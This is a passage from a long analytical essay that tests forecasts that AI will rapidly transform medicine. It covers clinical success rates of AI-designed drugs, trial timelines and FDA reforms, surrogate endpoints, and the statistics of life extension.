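| IQVIA, 2026 | AI-enabled programmes at small companies, over the latest three years | 75% succeeded | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| Conference analysis, 2026 | 117 drugs from 63 companies | 60 completed | 8 completed |

The sample sizes in the top row come from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 96% for Phase I and 17% to 69% for Phase II. The Phase II figure is therefore compatible with AI making drugs much better, much worse or no different.

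The Phase I advantage also depends on which baseline is used. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the historical success rate as 40–65%, but the FDA's rule of thumb is that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I. If the baseline is 70%, 21 successes out of 24 could be luck.

IQVIA, which runs trials and sells health data, made a fairer comparison between AI and non-AI programmes at companies of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, calls the AI group's lead in Phase I substantial, but warns that the group is fairly small and that success rates across the industry have not changed. Too few AI-designed drugs have been through Phase III to give a meaningful success rate.

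The conference analysis described in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) shows only how far drugs have progressed through trials. A drug can complete a trial and fail it, and many of the 57 that had not completed Phase I may have started recently. The analysis lists fewer completed Phase II programmes than Jayatunga and colleagues found two years earlier, so the two counts must use different definitions.

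### Good molecules and wrong targets

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a simple explanation for this pattern, if the pattern is real. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule reaches the blood and stays there long enough without toxic effects. AI can learn to predict these properties because chemists have measured them for very large numbers of molecules. Phase II is the first serious test of the target. If blocking an enzyme does not slow the disease, even a molecule that blocks it perfectly will fail, and AI has far fewer examples from which to learn which targets work in people.

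According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues have a less flattering explanation for the Phase I results: most AI programmes work on familiar biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland's data partly fit this explanation, because the largest share of the programmes in IQVIA's group used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. But familiar targets should also have raised the success rate in Phase II, and so far there is no sign of that.

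The difference between better molecules and better targets matters a great deal for cost. A drug's overall chance of approval is the product of its chances at each stage:

chance of approval = Phase I rate × Phase II rate × rate from Phase III to approval

The table tracks 100 drugs from the start of Phase I, assuming that half of those entering Phase III are approved. The top row matches today's success rate of roughly 10%.

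| Scenario | Phase I rate | Phase II rate | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly as now | 50% | 40% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Better molecules | 85% | 40% | 85 | 34 | 17 |
| Better targets | 50% | 68% | 50 | 34 | 17 |

Raising the Phase I success rate from 50% to 85% increases approvals from 10 to 17 for every 100 drugs that enter trials. But it also sends 1.7 times as many drugs into Phase II, so companies still run five Phase II trials for every approved drug. Better targets produce the same 17 approvals with only about three Phase II trials each. This supports Santoro's (2026) view that AI has transformed the search for molecules, which was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

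Faster preclinical work and higher success rates do not shorten any trial. Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years, four of them before human trials. If AI cuts those four years to one and a half, the drug arrives after nine and a half years, about 1.3 times as fast. Even if every drug succeeded in every phase, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield only ten times as many approvals, and the first extra approvals would still be years away. A larger increase would require more trials as well as better drugs.

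### Picking the patients

Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at the cancer start-up Noetik, thinks AI companies have concentrated on the wrong stage of drug development. In *AI After Drug Development*, he argues that the industry rarely lacks interesting ideas for drugs, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. About 95% of cancer drugs fail in trials. Often a small fraction of the patients in a failed trial did respond to the drug, and Noetik trains models on tumour samples to predict which patients will respond.

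If this brought the failure rate down to 70%, six times as many cancer drugs would succeed. That gain would be far larger than any that better molecules could achieve in Phase I, although a drug that helps only some patients is worth less than one that helps them all. Mahajan has a commercial interest in the idea, and he concedes that it is not obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

Merck and Moderna use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour and give the resulting treatment alongside an existing cancer drug. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) call the companies' Phase III trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but see it more as decision-making for individuals than as wholesale drug development.

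### Drugs that failed

Several early AI drugs did not work well against the diseases they targeted. Recursion, a US company that trains AI on images of cells, tested a drug called REC-994 for a condition affecting blood vessels in the brain. Fortune (2025) reports that the drug was safe but the mid-stage trial gave little evidence that it worked, and that the company's shares fell by more than 10%. The British company BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

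Exscientia, another British company, stopped developing a drug that blocks the A2A receptor after a competitor's results suggested that such drugs had limited effect. Exscientia's molecule may have been excellent, but the competitor's results cast doubt on the receptor as a target.

DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with a Japanese partner, attracted attention for how quickly they found it. The partners dropped it after Phase I even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies make such decisions for many reasons, including competition and business strategy, so the decision is little evidence of the molecule's quality.

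Most drugs designed without AI also fail, so these failures do not show that AI-designed drugs are worse. They do weaken the early hope that AI would avoid the usual high failure rate. Primack and Rychlewski report that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", after investors had put more than $40 billion into the field this decade.

### Isomorphic Labs and the drugs still to come

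Development of most of the drugs in these counts began before the best current models existed. A candidate with Phase II results in 2024 probably dates from about 2020 or earlier, when even AlphaFold was new. Today's methods may do better, but their success rates will not be available for years.

Isomorphic Labs is the most prominent example. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021 to turn the methods behind AlphaFold into drugs. On 17 November 2026 it announced it had raised $5 billion to expand its drug-design software and move its own drugs towards clinical trials. According to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, it also reported good preclinical results in cancer and immune disease. Dubach observes that Isomorphic leads on computer benchmarks but trails in clinical progress and lacks laboratories like those Insilico and Recursion own.

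Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. Mithril's programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects.

The next large test of an AI-designed molecule will probably come from Generate Biomedicines, a US company that used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma. The antibody acts on a known target, and Generate is aiming for a single injection every six months. Two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, began in early 2026 and should report in late 2028 or early 2029, some months before results are expected for rentosertib.

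## Clinical trials, approval and delivery

In 2025, getting a drug from the start of Phase I to approval took about ten years, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to IQVIA figures in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). At that pace, a drug that entered human trials on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients only at the end of Amodei's ten-year window. His medical forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as better drugs.

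### Where the years go

Before testing a new drug in people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The application includes a protocol, which sets out who will take part, what doses they will get and what doctors will measure. It also includes evidence on the drug's safety in animals and on how the company makes the drug. Companies can ask the FDA for a meeting before filing. The time from that request to the filing averages 380 days, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA.

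The FDA then has 30 days to object. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and each hospital negotiates a contract and a budget. These steps can delay the first patient by up to 13 months. Hospitals then recruit patients, give them the drug and follow them until doctors have measured the endpoint. Most drugs go through this cycle at least three times before the company applies for approval, and the FDA normally takes about ten months to review the application.

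Time also passes between trials, while companies study the results, raise money and plan the next one. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put these gaps at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. The gaps then grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

| Part of the calendar | Time it takes now | What could shorten it |
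|---|---|---|
| Design and application | 380 days on average from the first request for an FDA meeting | AI drafting and dose selection; clearer rules on what data to submit |
| Permission to start | 30 days at the FDA, plus the ethics committee | A single ethics review for all hospitals |
| Setting up hospitals | 90 days is the target, but often more than 160 | Standard contracts |
| Recruitment | 16.3 months on average | AI searches of health records |
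| Dosing and follow-up | Weeks for some infections, three to five years for osteoporosis | Drugs with larger effects; earlier endpoints |
| Review | About ten months | Faster procedures at the FDA |
| Gaps between trials | 17 months per drug in 2024 | Earlier planning and decisions |

Thinking takes up much of the time in the design stage and some of the time in the gaps. In the other rows, people are mostly waiting for sign-off, patients or outcomes.

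### What AI has shortened so far

The best evidence concerns recruitment. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, built a tool that reads health records and judges whether patients qualify for a heart failure trial. *AI Screening for Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment* describes a randomised comparison of the tool with ordinary screening by staff. Of 2,242 patients screened with AI, 458 were eligible and 35 joined the trial. Staff screened 2,234 patients and found 284 eligible, of whom 19 joined, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*.

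The AI nearly doubled enrolment, but so few people joined that the true effect could be anywhere from a roughly 5% increase to a tripling. In both groups, more than nine in ten eligible patients did not join. Better searching finds candidates, but somebody still has to persuade them, and they may live too far away or prefer their current treatment.

Evidence for other tasks is weaker. In a user study, a system called TrialGPT cut patient screening time by 42.6%, but nobody has shown that busy hospitals would save as much, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. According to Applied Clinical Trials, drug companies surveyed about their use of AI reported an average time saving of 18%, but two thirds had little confidence in the accuracy of the AI's data.

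Researchers at Tufts University estimate that AI agents could save about 18 weeks across cancer drug trials, mostly through faster enrolment, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *AI can deliver gains of $21m per drug development programme*. Axios also covered the analysis in *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). The saving would be useful, but it is only about 3.5% of a ten-year programme. Ken Getz, who runs the Tufts centre, told PharmaVoice that additions to trials generally make them longer, so even a modest saving would be unusual.

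AI may help more by improving trial design. One study cited by HHS found that companies could have wholly or partly avoided 45% of the changes they made to protocols after trials had begun. An AI that spotted an impractical entry requirement before enrolment began could prevent months of delay, although nobody seems to have measured this yet.

None of these gains appears in the industry's averages. Average enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, and Roland finds no sign yet that AI has made development faster overall. The ten-year figure is weak evidence about recent AI tools, because a drug approved in 2025 typically entered Phase I around 2015. The rise in enrolment time is more discouraging because it is more recent.

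### Whether a strong drug could take one year

Amodei blames much of the delay on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need large trials to find out whether it is worth taking. A very effective drug needs a smaller trial, and regulators have faster procedures for it. Amodei expects such drugs to take about a year from start to finish. He argues that medicine could change radically in five to ten years if companies tested many of them in parallel and each needed only a few attempts.

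Statisticians have a standard formula for checking the first part of this argument. It applies to trials that count events such as deaths, relapses or fractures:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the risk of an event at any given moment for patients on the drug divided by the risk for patients in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means the drug lowers that risk by 20%. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size, and the 4 applies when the two groups are equally large.

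A trial needs about 630 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8, but only about 65 to detect a ratio of 0.5 (a drug that halves the risk). The number of patients it needs also depends on how common the events are. The table assumes that doctors follow every patient for a year.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patients needed if half of untreated patients die within a year | People needed if 2% of untreated people have a fracture within a year |
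|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,800 | 5,900 | 150,000 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 1,360 | 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 165 | 4,300 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 40 | 1,000 |

(The formula is only approximate in the bottom row, where there are so few events.)

Amodei is right that strong drugs need much shorter trials. Suppose hospitals can recruit 50 patients a month for a trial in the deadly cancer. With the weaker drug (0.8), recruitment takes 27 months and the whole trial takes 39 months. With the stronger one (0.5), recruitment takes just over three months and the whole trial takes 15 months.

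But the 15 months don't include Phase I, Phase II, setting up the hospitals or the FDA's review. Doctors could shorten the follow-up by enrolling more patients, since 540 patients followed for three months each would produce the same 65 deaths. At 50 a month, however, recruiting 540 patients takes eleven months, so the result would arrive only a month or two sooner. The length of a strong drug's trial therefore depends largely on the speed of recruitment. If hospitals could recruit 200 patients a month, this trial would take less than six months.

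Small trials also reveal little about safety. In the 165-patient trial, about 82 people take the drug. If it causes a serious side effect in one person in a hundred, there is a 44% chance that none of the 82 will have it. People with a rapidly fatal cancer may accept that risk, but healthy people considering a pill they would take for thirty years to prevent dementia probably should not.

Effective drugs also make later drugs harder to test. Once a treatment halves the death rate, researchers will usually have to test the next one against it. If the new drug lowers the remaining risk by another 20%, its trial needs 630 deaths to detect that benefit, among patients who now die much less often.

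### What better drugs leave unchanged

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* after Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might soon take a year. She points out that a higher success rate would not make any hospital recruit patients faster. Companies would still have to satisfy unclear rules, ship refrigerated vials across several states and wait for patients' bodies to respond.

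This is a good reply to the idea that confidence in a drug shortens its trial, but it is less convincing for drugs with very large effects, which do need fewer patients. Teslo's strongest example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries. 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

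The reason is that the trials' endpoint, fracture, is infrequent even in people with weak bones. A Phase III trial therefore typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. These sizes fit the right-hand column of the table above. A hazard ratio of 0.8 requires 35,000 person-years, or about 12,000 people for three years.

Slow trials also discourage investors from funding whole areas of medicine, because each year of testing uses up a year of patent protection. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted quick measurements in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Companies invested 112% more in blood cancers. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drugs but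 not trials, investment may therefore shift further towards diseases where a treatment's effects can be measured quickly.

A commenter on the Asimov Press essay asked whether AI could make patient monitoring cheap enough that long trials would no longer deter investors. Teslo's figures for osteoporosis trials work out to roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per participant, which leaves plenty of room for savings. Cheaper monitoring would let companies run more long trials at once, but it would not shorten the wait for fractures to occur.

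Early trials also provide data that AI models need on how drugs behave in the human body, which researchers often cannot predict from animals. In the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen describe how scientists tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s. It did little for memory but unexpectedly reduced hallucinations. Researchers later paired it with a second drug that blocked its side effects in the gut, and the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. Teslo argues that AI models trained mostly on cells and animals will not come close to certainty about patients until they have far more data like this. Researchers therefore need to run more trials to make predictions good enough to shorten later ones.

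### Why the COVID-19 vaccines were fast

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of fast approval. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published. An AI that could design vaccines instantly would have saved at most two of those days. Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith found that AI played little or no part in the vaccines' success, according to Mind Matters' *Will AI Really Change Drug Development?*.

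Several unusual conditions made the speed possible. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target. According to Funk and Smith, US government support for the companies came to $14 billion. Public money let companies overlap testing phases and manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as it arrived, and tens of thousands of people volunteered within months.

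In Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. Of these, 170 caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The trial reached that total in less than four months because infection was so common. If the disease had struck one person in 10,000 each year, the placebo group would have had about two cases a year.

The trials also required all the usual work. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* lists manufacturing doses to trial standards, negotiating insurance, predicting which countries would have the most infections and reporting every adverse event in almost real time. It says the trial process worked as well during the pandemic as it ever had.

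Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the vaccines in about two months. Critics have a fair point about the several weeks that passed between the trial results and authorisation. But two months after the sequence was published, no trial participant had received a dose of Moderna's vaccine, and two months after the first injection, the company had only early safety and antibody results. Researchers would probably have had to infect volunteers deliberately to learn that soon whether the vaccine prevented disease. Collison notes in *Bureaucratic and logistical roadblocks, not the science, stand in our way* that the UK allowed such trials and the US did not.

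Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, also complains that the response to later variants of the virus was far slower. The urgency had gone, although the technology was no worse. The vaccines show that a strong product can get through testing in nine months when outcomes arrive quickly and governments treat delay as an emergency. Trials of a drug for an aggressive cancer could produce outcomes quickly, but trials of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could not, unless doctors found something to measure long before symptoms began.

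### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, cholesterol can stand in for heart attacks, and tumour size on a scan can stand in for survival. Surrogates save time because a drug may change them within weeks or months. They also reduce the number of patients a trial needs, because a measurement such as bone density gives information about everyone in the trial, whereas only a few participants break a bone.

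The FDA can use a procedure called accelerated approval to approve a drug based on a surrogate that nobody has fully validated. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial doesn't confirm it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* explains.

In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab, a drug that starves tumours of blood, for advanced breast cancer because it lengthened progression-free survival, the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies. Later trials found that patients on the drug did not live longer, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. Progression-free survival does predict overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer, according to the think tank IFP, so its reliability as a surrogate depends on the type of cancer.

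To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that when a drug improves the early measurement, it also improves the real outcome by a corresponding amount. They need results for many drugs from trials that measured both, so somebody must first run the long trials that the surrogate is supposed to replace.

In December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. The project behind this decision combined data on more than 160,000 patients from 52 randomised trials, according to the conference notes *Session XI Federal Perspectives*. It took 12 years, which Teslo attributes mainly to trial data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and an opaque FDA procedure. AI could have done the analysis much faster and could perhaps have helped to standardise the data, but the data existed only because companies had spent decades counting fractures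 in trials.

A surrogate that worked for older drugs can also fail for a new kind of drug. In 1990 Lawrence Riggs and colleagues reported that sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures. The new bone was dense but weak, and other fractures became more common. Amodei expects AI to invent new forms of therapy, and past trials are a poor guide to whether surrogates will work for them.

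### Changing the rules

Amodei and Teslo both want regulators to accept more surrogates, but otherwise they focus on different reforms. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to produce more drug candidates than the present regulatory system can handle. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity, dose and how the body processes a drug, so that they can drop the corresponding experiments as soon as the predictions are good enough.

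He also proposes synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with a prediction of how they would have fared without the drug. This could nearly halve the number of patients a trial has to recruit. But people who join trials are often healthier than other patients with the same disease, so a useless drug can look effective. The method is safest for drugs whose effects are too large for such differences to explain.

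Teslo mainly proposes getting more drugs into small human trials quickly. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the review. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the US. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol.

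Teslo's reform would help Amodei's, because more small trials would supply the human data that AI predictions need for training and checking. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should test any model used to support approval against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models.

The US government has already adopted some of these ideas. In June 2026 HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, partly because China had overtaken the US in the number of early trials. The FDA told companies which manufacturing data they could leave out of a first application, and its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that this could save them 6 to 12 months. The agency also proposed a pilot in which outside experts, such as university hospitals, help companies prepare their applications. It formally launched the pilot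 on 15 September, according to Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026). BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reports that applications should start in 2027.

The pilot is much more limited than the Australian system because the FDA still makes every decision. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the pilot aims to shorten the preparation before the FDA's 30-day review without changing the review itself. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (Cooley, 2026) describes a separate proposal for Congress to create an optional faster route for some Phase I trials, with more reliance on existing evidence and alternatives to animal tests.

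The largest change to late-stage trials is in how many a company must run. The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials. Its draft guidance of June 2026 lists one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the first option, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). The change partly reflects existing practice. Robert Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, drugs most often had one supporting study.

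Dropping the second trial saves more money than time, because companies often run both at once, as Generate Biomedicines is doing with its asthma antibody. It also weakens the safeguard against useless drugs, which by the usual standard have a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The FDA therefore wants the single trial to be highly persuasive or the supporting evidence to be strong. The powerful drugs Amodei has in mind are more likely to meet that requirement than the marginal ones that companies mostly produce today.

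Other changes speed up approval or avoid large trials. Under a new voucher scheme for drugs of national priority, the median approval took 54.5 days instead of the usual ten months, according to *Session XI Federal Perspectives*. The same notes describe a route for treatments tailored to a single patient's mutation, such as the gene-editing therapy that doctors made for a baby known as KJ. The developer does not need to run a trial in a large population, but has to know the molecular fault and how the disease normally progresses, and show that the treatment reaches its target.

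HHS estimates that its reforms could halve the time US trials take, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). The specific savings fall short of that. A voucher review saves about eight months, and the AI agents in the Tufts analysis save four. Even if companies also eliminated every gap between trials, a ten-year programme would still take around seven and a half years. Most of the remaining time is recruitment, treatment and follow-up, which only larger treatment effects, faster enrolment or earlier endpoints can shorten.

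### Making the drug and getting it to patients

Amodei is not very worried about what happens after approval, because he thinks medicine has a better record than most technologies of getting its inventions into use. That is true of many pills in rich countries. But the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people still had hepatitis C in 2022, about eight years after pills that cure more than 95% of patients came on the market. The IQVIA Institute reports that 30 of the 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 were available only in China.

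In their podcast, Jacob Trefethen, a funder of medical research, and the science writer Saloni Dattani discuss the obstacles a drug faces, starting with discovery, animal models, efficacy and safety, then manufacturing, health systems, funding and public trust. Trefethen is hopeful about small-molecule drugs, which usually come as pills, because manufacturers already know how to make them very cheaply. An AI that found the right combination of existing pills for each patient could help many people without requiring a new industry. He worries more about access to antibodies, gene editing and transplants.

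Manufacturing is hardest for treatments made from living cells, since a company may have to collect, alter and return each patient's own cells. Matthew Durdy, who works with companies in this field, told a UK Parliament committee that manufacturing was only one of four bottlenecks. A larger factory does not help if hospitals have no trained staff to give the treatment or nobody will pay for it. AI could design a better process and cut the cost of quality control, but someone would still have to build the factory and show regulators that its product was consistent.

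A more radical argument is that the size of the whole economy limits medical progress. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write that no amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925. The machine needs liquid helium to cool its magnets, sensitive radio electronics to pick up faint signals from the body, and affordable computers to turn those signals into pictures. Other industries developed all of these for their own purposes, and the computers were not available until the 1970s.

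Their second example is penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. It remained a laboratory curiosity until the Second World War, when engineers used methods from the production of explosives, fuel and rubber to make it in bulk. Barnett and colleagues expect future treatments, such as machines that repair cells molecule by molecule, to depend on industries that do not yet exist. They conclude that AI will help medicine most by doing all kinds of work throughout the economy. Their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks for AI software engineers, so this conclusion suits its business.

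The examples support only the narrower claim that medicine lacked particular tools and suppliers, rather than a larger economy. An economy ten times the size of 1925's, with the same technology, still could not have built an MRI scanner. A targeted effort can sometimes create the missing tools and suppliers quickly. In 1941 doctors ran out of penicillin while treating their first patient, who died. Three years later, American factories were making enough for the Allied armies.

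The best reply is that many valuable treatments need no new industry. *Cure all diseases* (Dattani, 2026) argues that medicine has progressed much further within people's lifetimes than most of them realise, and that it could be progressing faster. Today's economy already produces vaccines, statins and GLP-1 drugs for hundreds of millions of people. Similar products could plausibly deliver most of Amodei's list, including better treatment for infections, heart disease and diabetes. Barnett and colleagues write mainly about extending lifespans past 120, where their case is stronger because nobody knows whether any pill could do it.

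## Ageing research and the problem of slow feedback

Amodei's boldest medical forecast is that the human lifespan will double, to about 150 years. He repeated it at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, saying it could happen in as little as five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The forecast depends on treating ageing itself, because curing diseases one at a time would not extend lives that far.

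Ageing is the gradual loss of function that makes most diseases of later life more likely. A cancer drug treats a tumour but does not reverse ageing in the patient's heart or brain. A treatment for ageing would slow or reverse changes that contribute to many diseases, such as DNA damage or a build-up of waste inside cells. If it worked, cancer, heart disease and dementia would all come later.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would give a 70-year-old the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and would add about eight years of life. If treatments remove a share s of the risk at every age, then

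years gained = 8 × log₂(1/(1 − s))

| Share of the risk of death removed at every age | Years of life gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |
| 99.7% | 67 |

Cancer causes roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so a complete cure would add less than three years to life expectancy. To raise life expectancy to about 150, medicine would have to remove 99.7% of the risk of death at every age. A 90-year-old would then be about as likely to die as a 23-year-old is today.

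Slowing ageing looks more manageable, at least for the young. A 30-year-old who would otherwise die at 82 could reach 150 by ageing at 43% of the normal speed. To reach the same age, a 70-year-old with 15 years left would have to age at less than a fifth of the normal speed, or become biologically younger.

### Why the experiments take so long

The most direct test of a treatment for ageing is to see how long treated animals live.

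| Species | Typical lifespan | Lifelong experiments that fit end to end into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 3 weeks | about 170 |
| Fruit fly | 10 weeks | about 50 |
| Mouse | 2.5 years | 4 |
| Rhesus monkey | 27 years | none |
| Human | 80 years | none |

Researchers can save time by treating mice that are already old, but results in mice often do not carry over to longer-lived species. Mice that lack a working receptor for growth hormone can live about 40% longer than normal. People with the equivalent mutation rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they do not live noticeably longer.

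Monkeys are a better guide, but studying them takes far longer. In the late 1980s two US teams began testing whether feeding rhesus monkeys less would extend their lives, as it does in rats and mice. About 25 years later, one team reported longer lives and the other did not, perhaps because the monkeys' diets and starting ages differed. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit, a company that works on ageing, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

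Trials in people need not last a lifetime, because a treatment that works should soon reduce deaths among old people. The sample-size formula for clinical trials gives a rough estimate of how many participants a trial would need. The table assumes that researchers treat half of a group of 70-year-olds and follow everyone for five years, and that 2% of the untreated half die in the first year.

| Effect of the treatment | Risk of death relative to untreated people | People needed |
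|---|---|---|
| Makes the body 20 years younger at once | 0.18 | about 160 |
| Makes the body 2 years younger at once | 0.84 | about 10,000 |
| Halves the speed of ageing from then on | Falls gradually to 0.81 | about 26,000 |

Dramatic rejuvenation would be easy to detect, which supports Amodei's view that powerful treatments need only short trials. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would be harder to detect, even though it would roughly double the years people had left. After five years, people taking it would be biologically only two and a half years younger than the comparison group, so the trial would have to be enormous to detect the effect.

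Nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within Amodei's timeframe. The oldest person on reliable record died in 1997 at 122. Even if ageing stopped today, nobody would turn 150 before the 2050s. A decade of compressed progress could at most produce a treatment that doctors have good reason to expect will let people live to 150.

### The case for 150

Amodei first argues from history that doubling life expectancy to 150 in a compressed century would be "on trend", because it rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. This assumes that the trend multiplies life expectancy. If the trend adds years instead, another 35-year rise would bring the average to 110.

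Life expectancy also rose for a different reason early in the century, when the gains came mainly from fewer deaths among children and middle-aged people, according to TIME. Suppose a quarter of all children die at age one and everyone else dies at 70. Life expectancy, which is an average, is then about 53. If doctors save all the children, it rises to 70, even though nobody lives past 70. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, a much smaller gain than in life expectancy at birth.

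Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would take different treatments from those that prevented early deaths, and claims only that a change of this size has happened before. But a vaccine can add 70 years to a child's life by preventing one infection, and no comparable treatment is available for an 80-year-old, who faces many diseases at once.

Amodei's second argument is that drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% with limited ill effects. The most thoroughly repeated work is on mice. In 2009 three US laboratories reported that rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system, extended lifespan by 14% in females and 9% in males, measured by the age at which 90% of the animals had died, even though treatment began in late middle age. More recently, a German team combined rapamycin with a cancer drug and extended mouse lifespans by about 30%. The lower end of Amodei's range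 is therefore plausible for rodents, but even a 50% increase would extend a human lifespan of 80 years to only 120.

Amodei argues that humans cannot be at a theoretical limit on lifespan, because some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that a vertebrate can live that long, but they don't show whether a drug could make a human body last as long.

*Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, offers a way to think about the difference. It compares the body to a town where houses produce rubbish and trucks remove it. Leaving out random variation, the model behind it is

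yearly change in damage = ηt − βX/(X + κ)

X is the amount of damage, t is age, and κ sets how soon the trucks become busy. The number of houses grows with age at a steady rate η, while the trucks can remove at most β a year. Damage stays under control until about the age β/η, when the houses start producing damage faster than the trucks can remove it. To double that age, a treatment must halve η or double β. Clearing existing damage once would change neither, so it would help only for a limited time.

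According to the chapter, evolution lowered η by seven orders of magnitude between yeast and humans, so the rate can change. But evolution did this over more than a billion years by altering whole organisms. The chapter also suggests that humans, already the longest-lived primates, may be close to their natural limit.

### Slowing gains and a maximum that has not moved

Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024) make the main statistical case against radical life extension in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They analysed national death records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries whose people live longest, including Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. They used these records to calculate how fast life expectancy was rising, how widely ages at death varied, and how far death rates would have to fall to raise life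 expectancy further.

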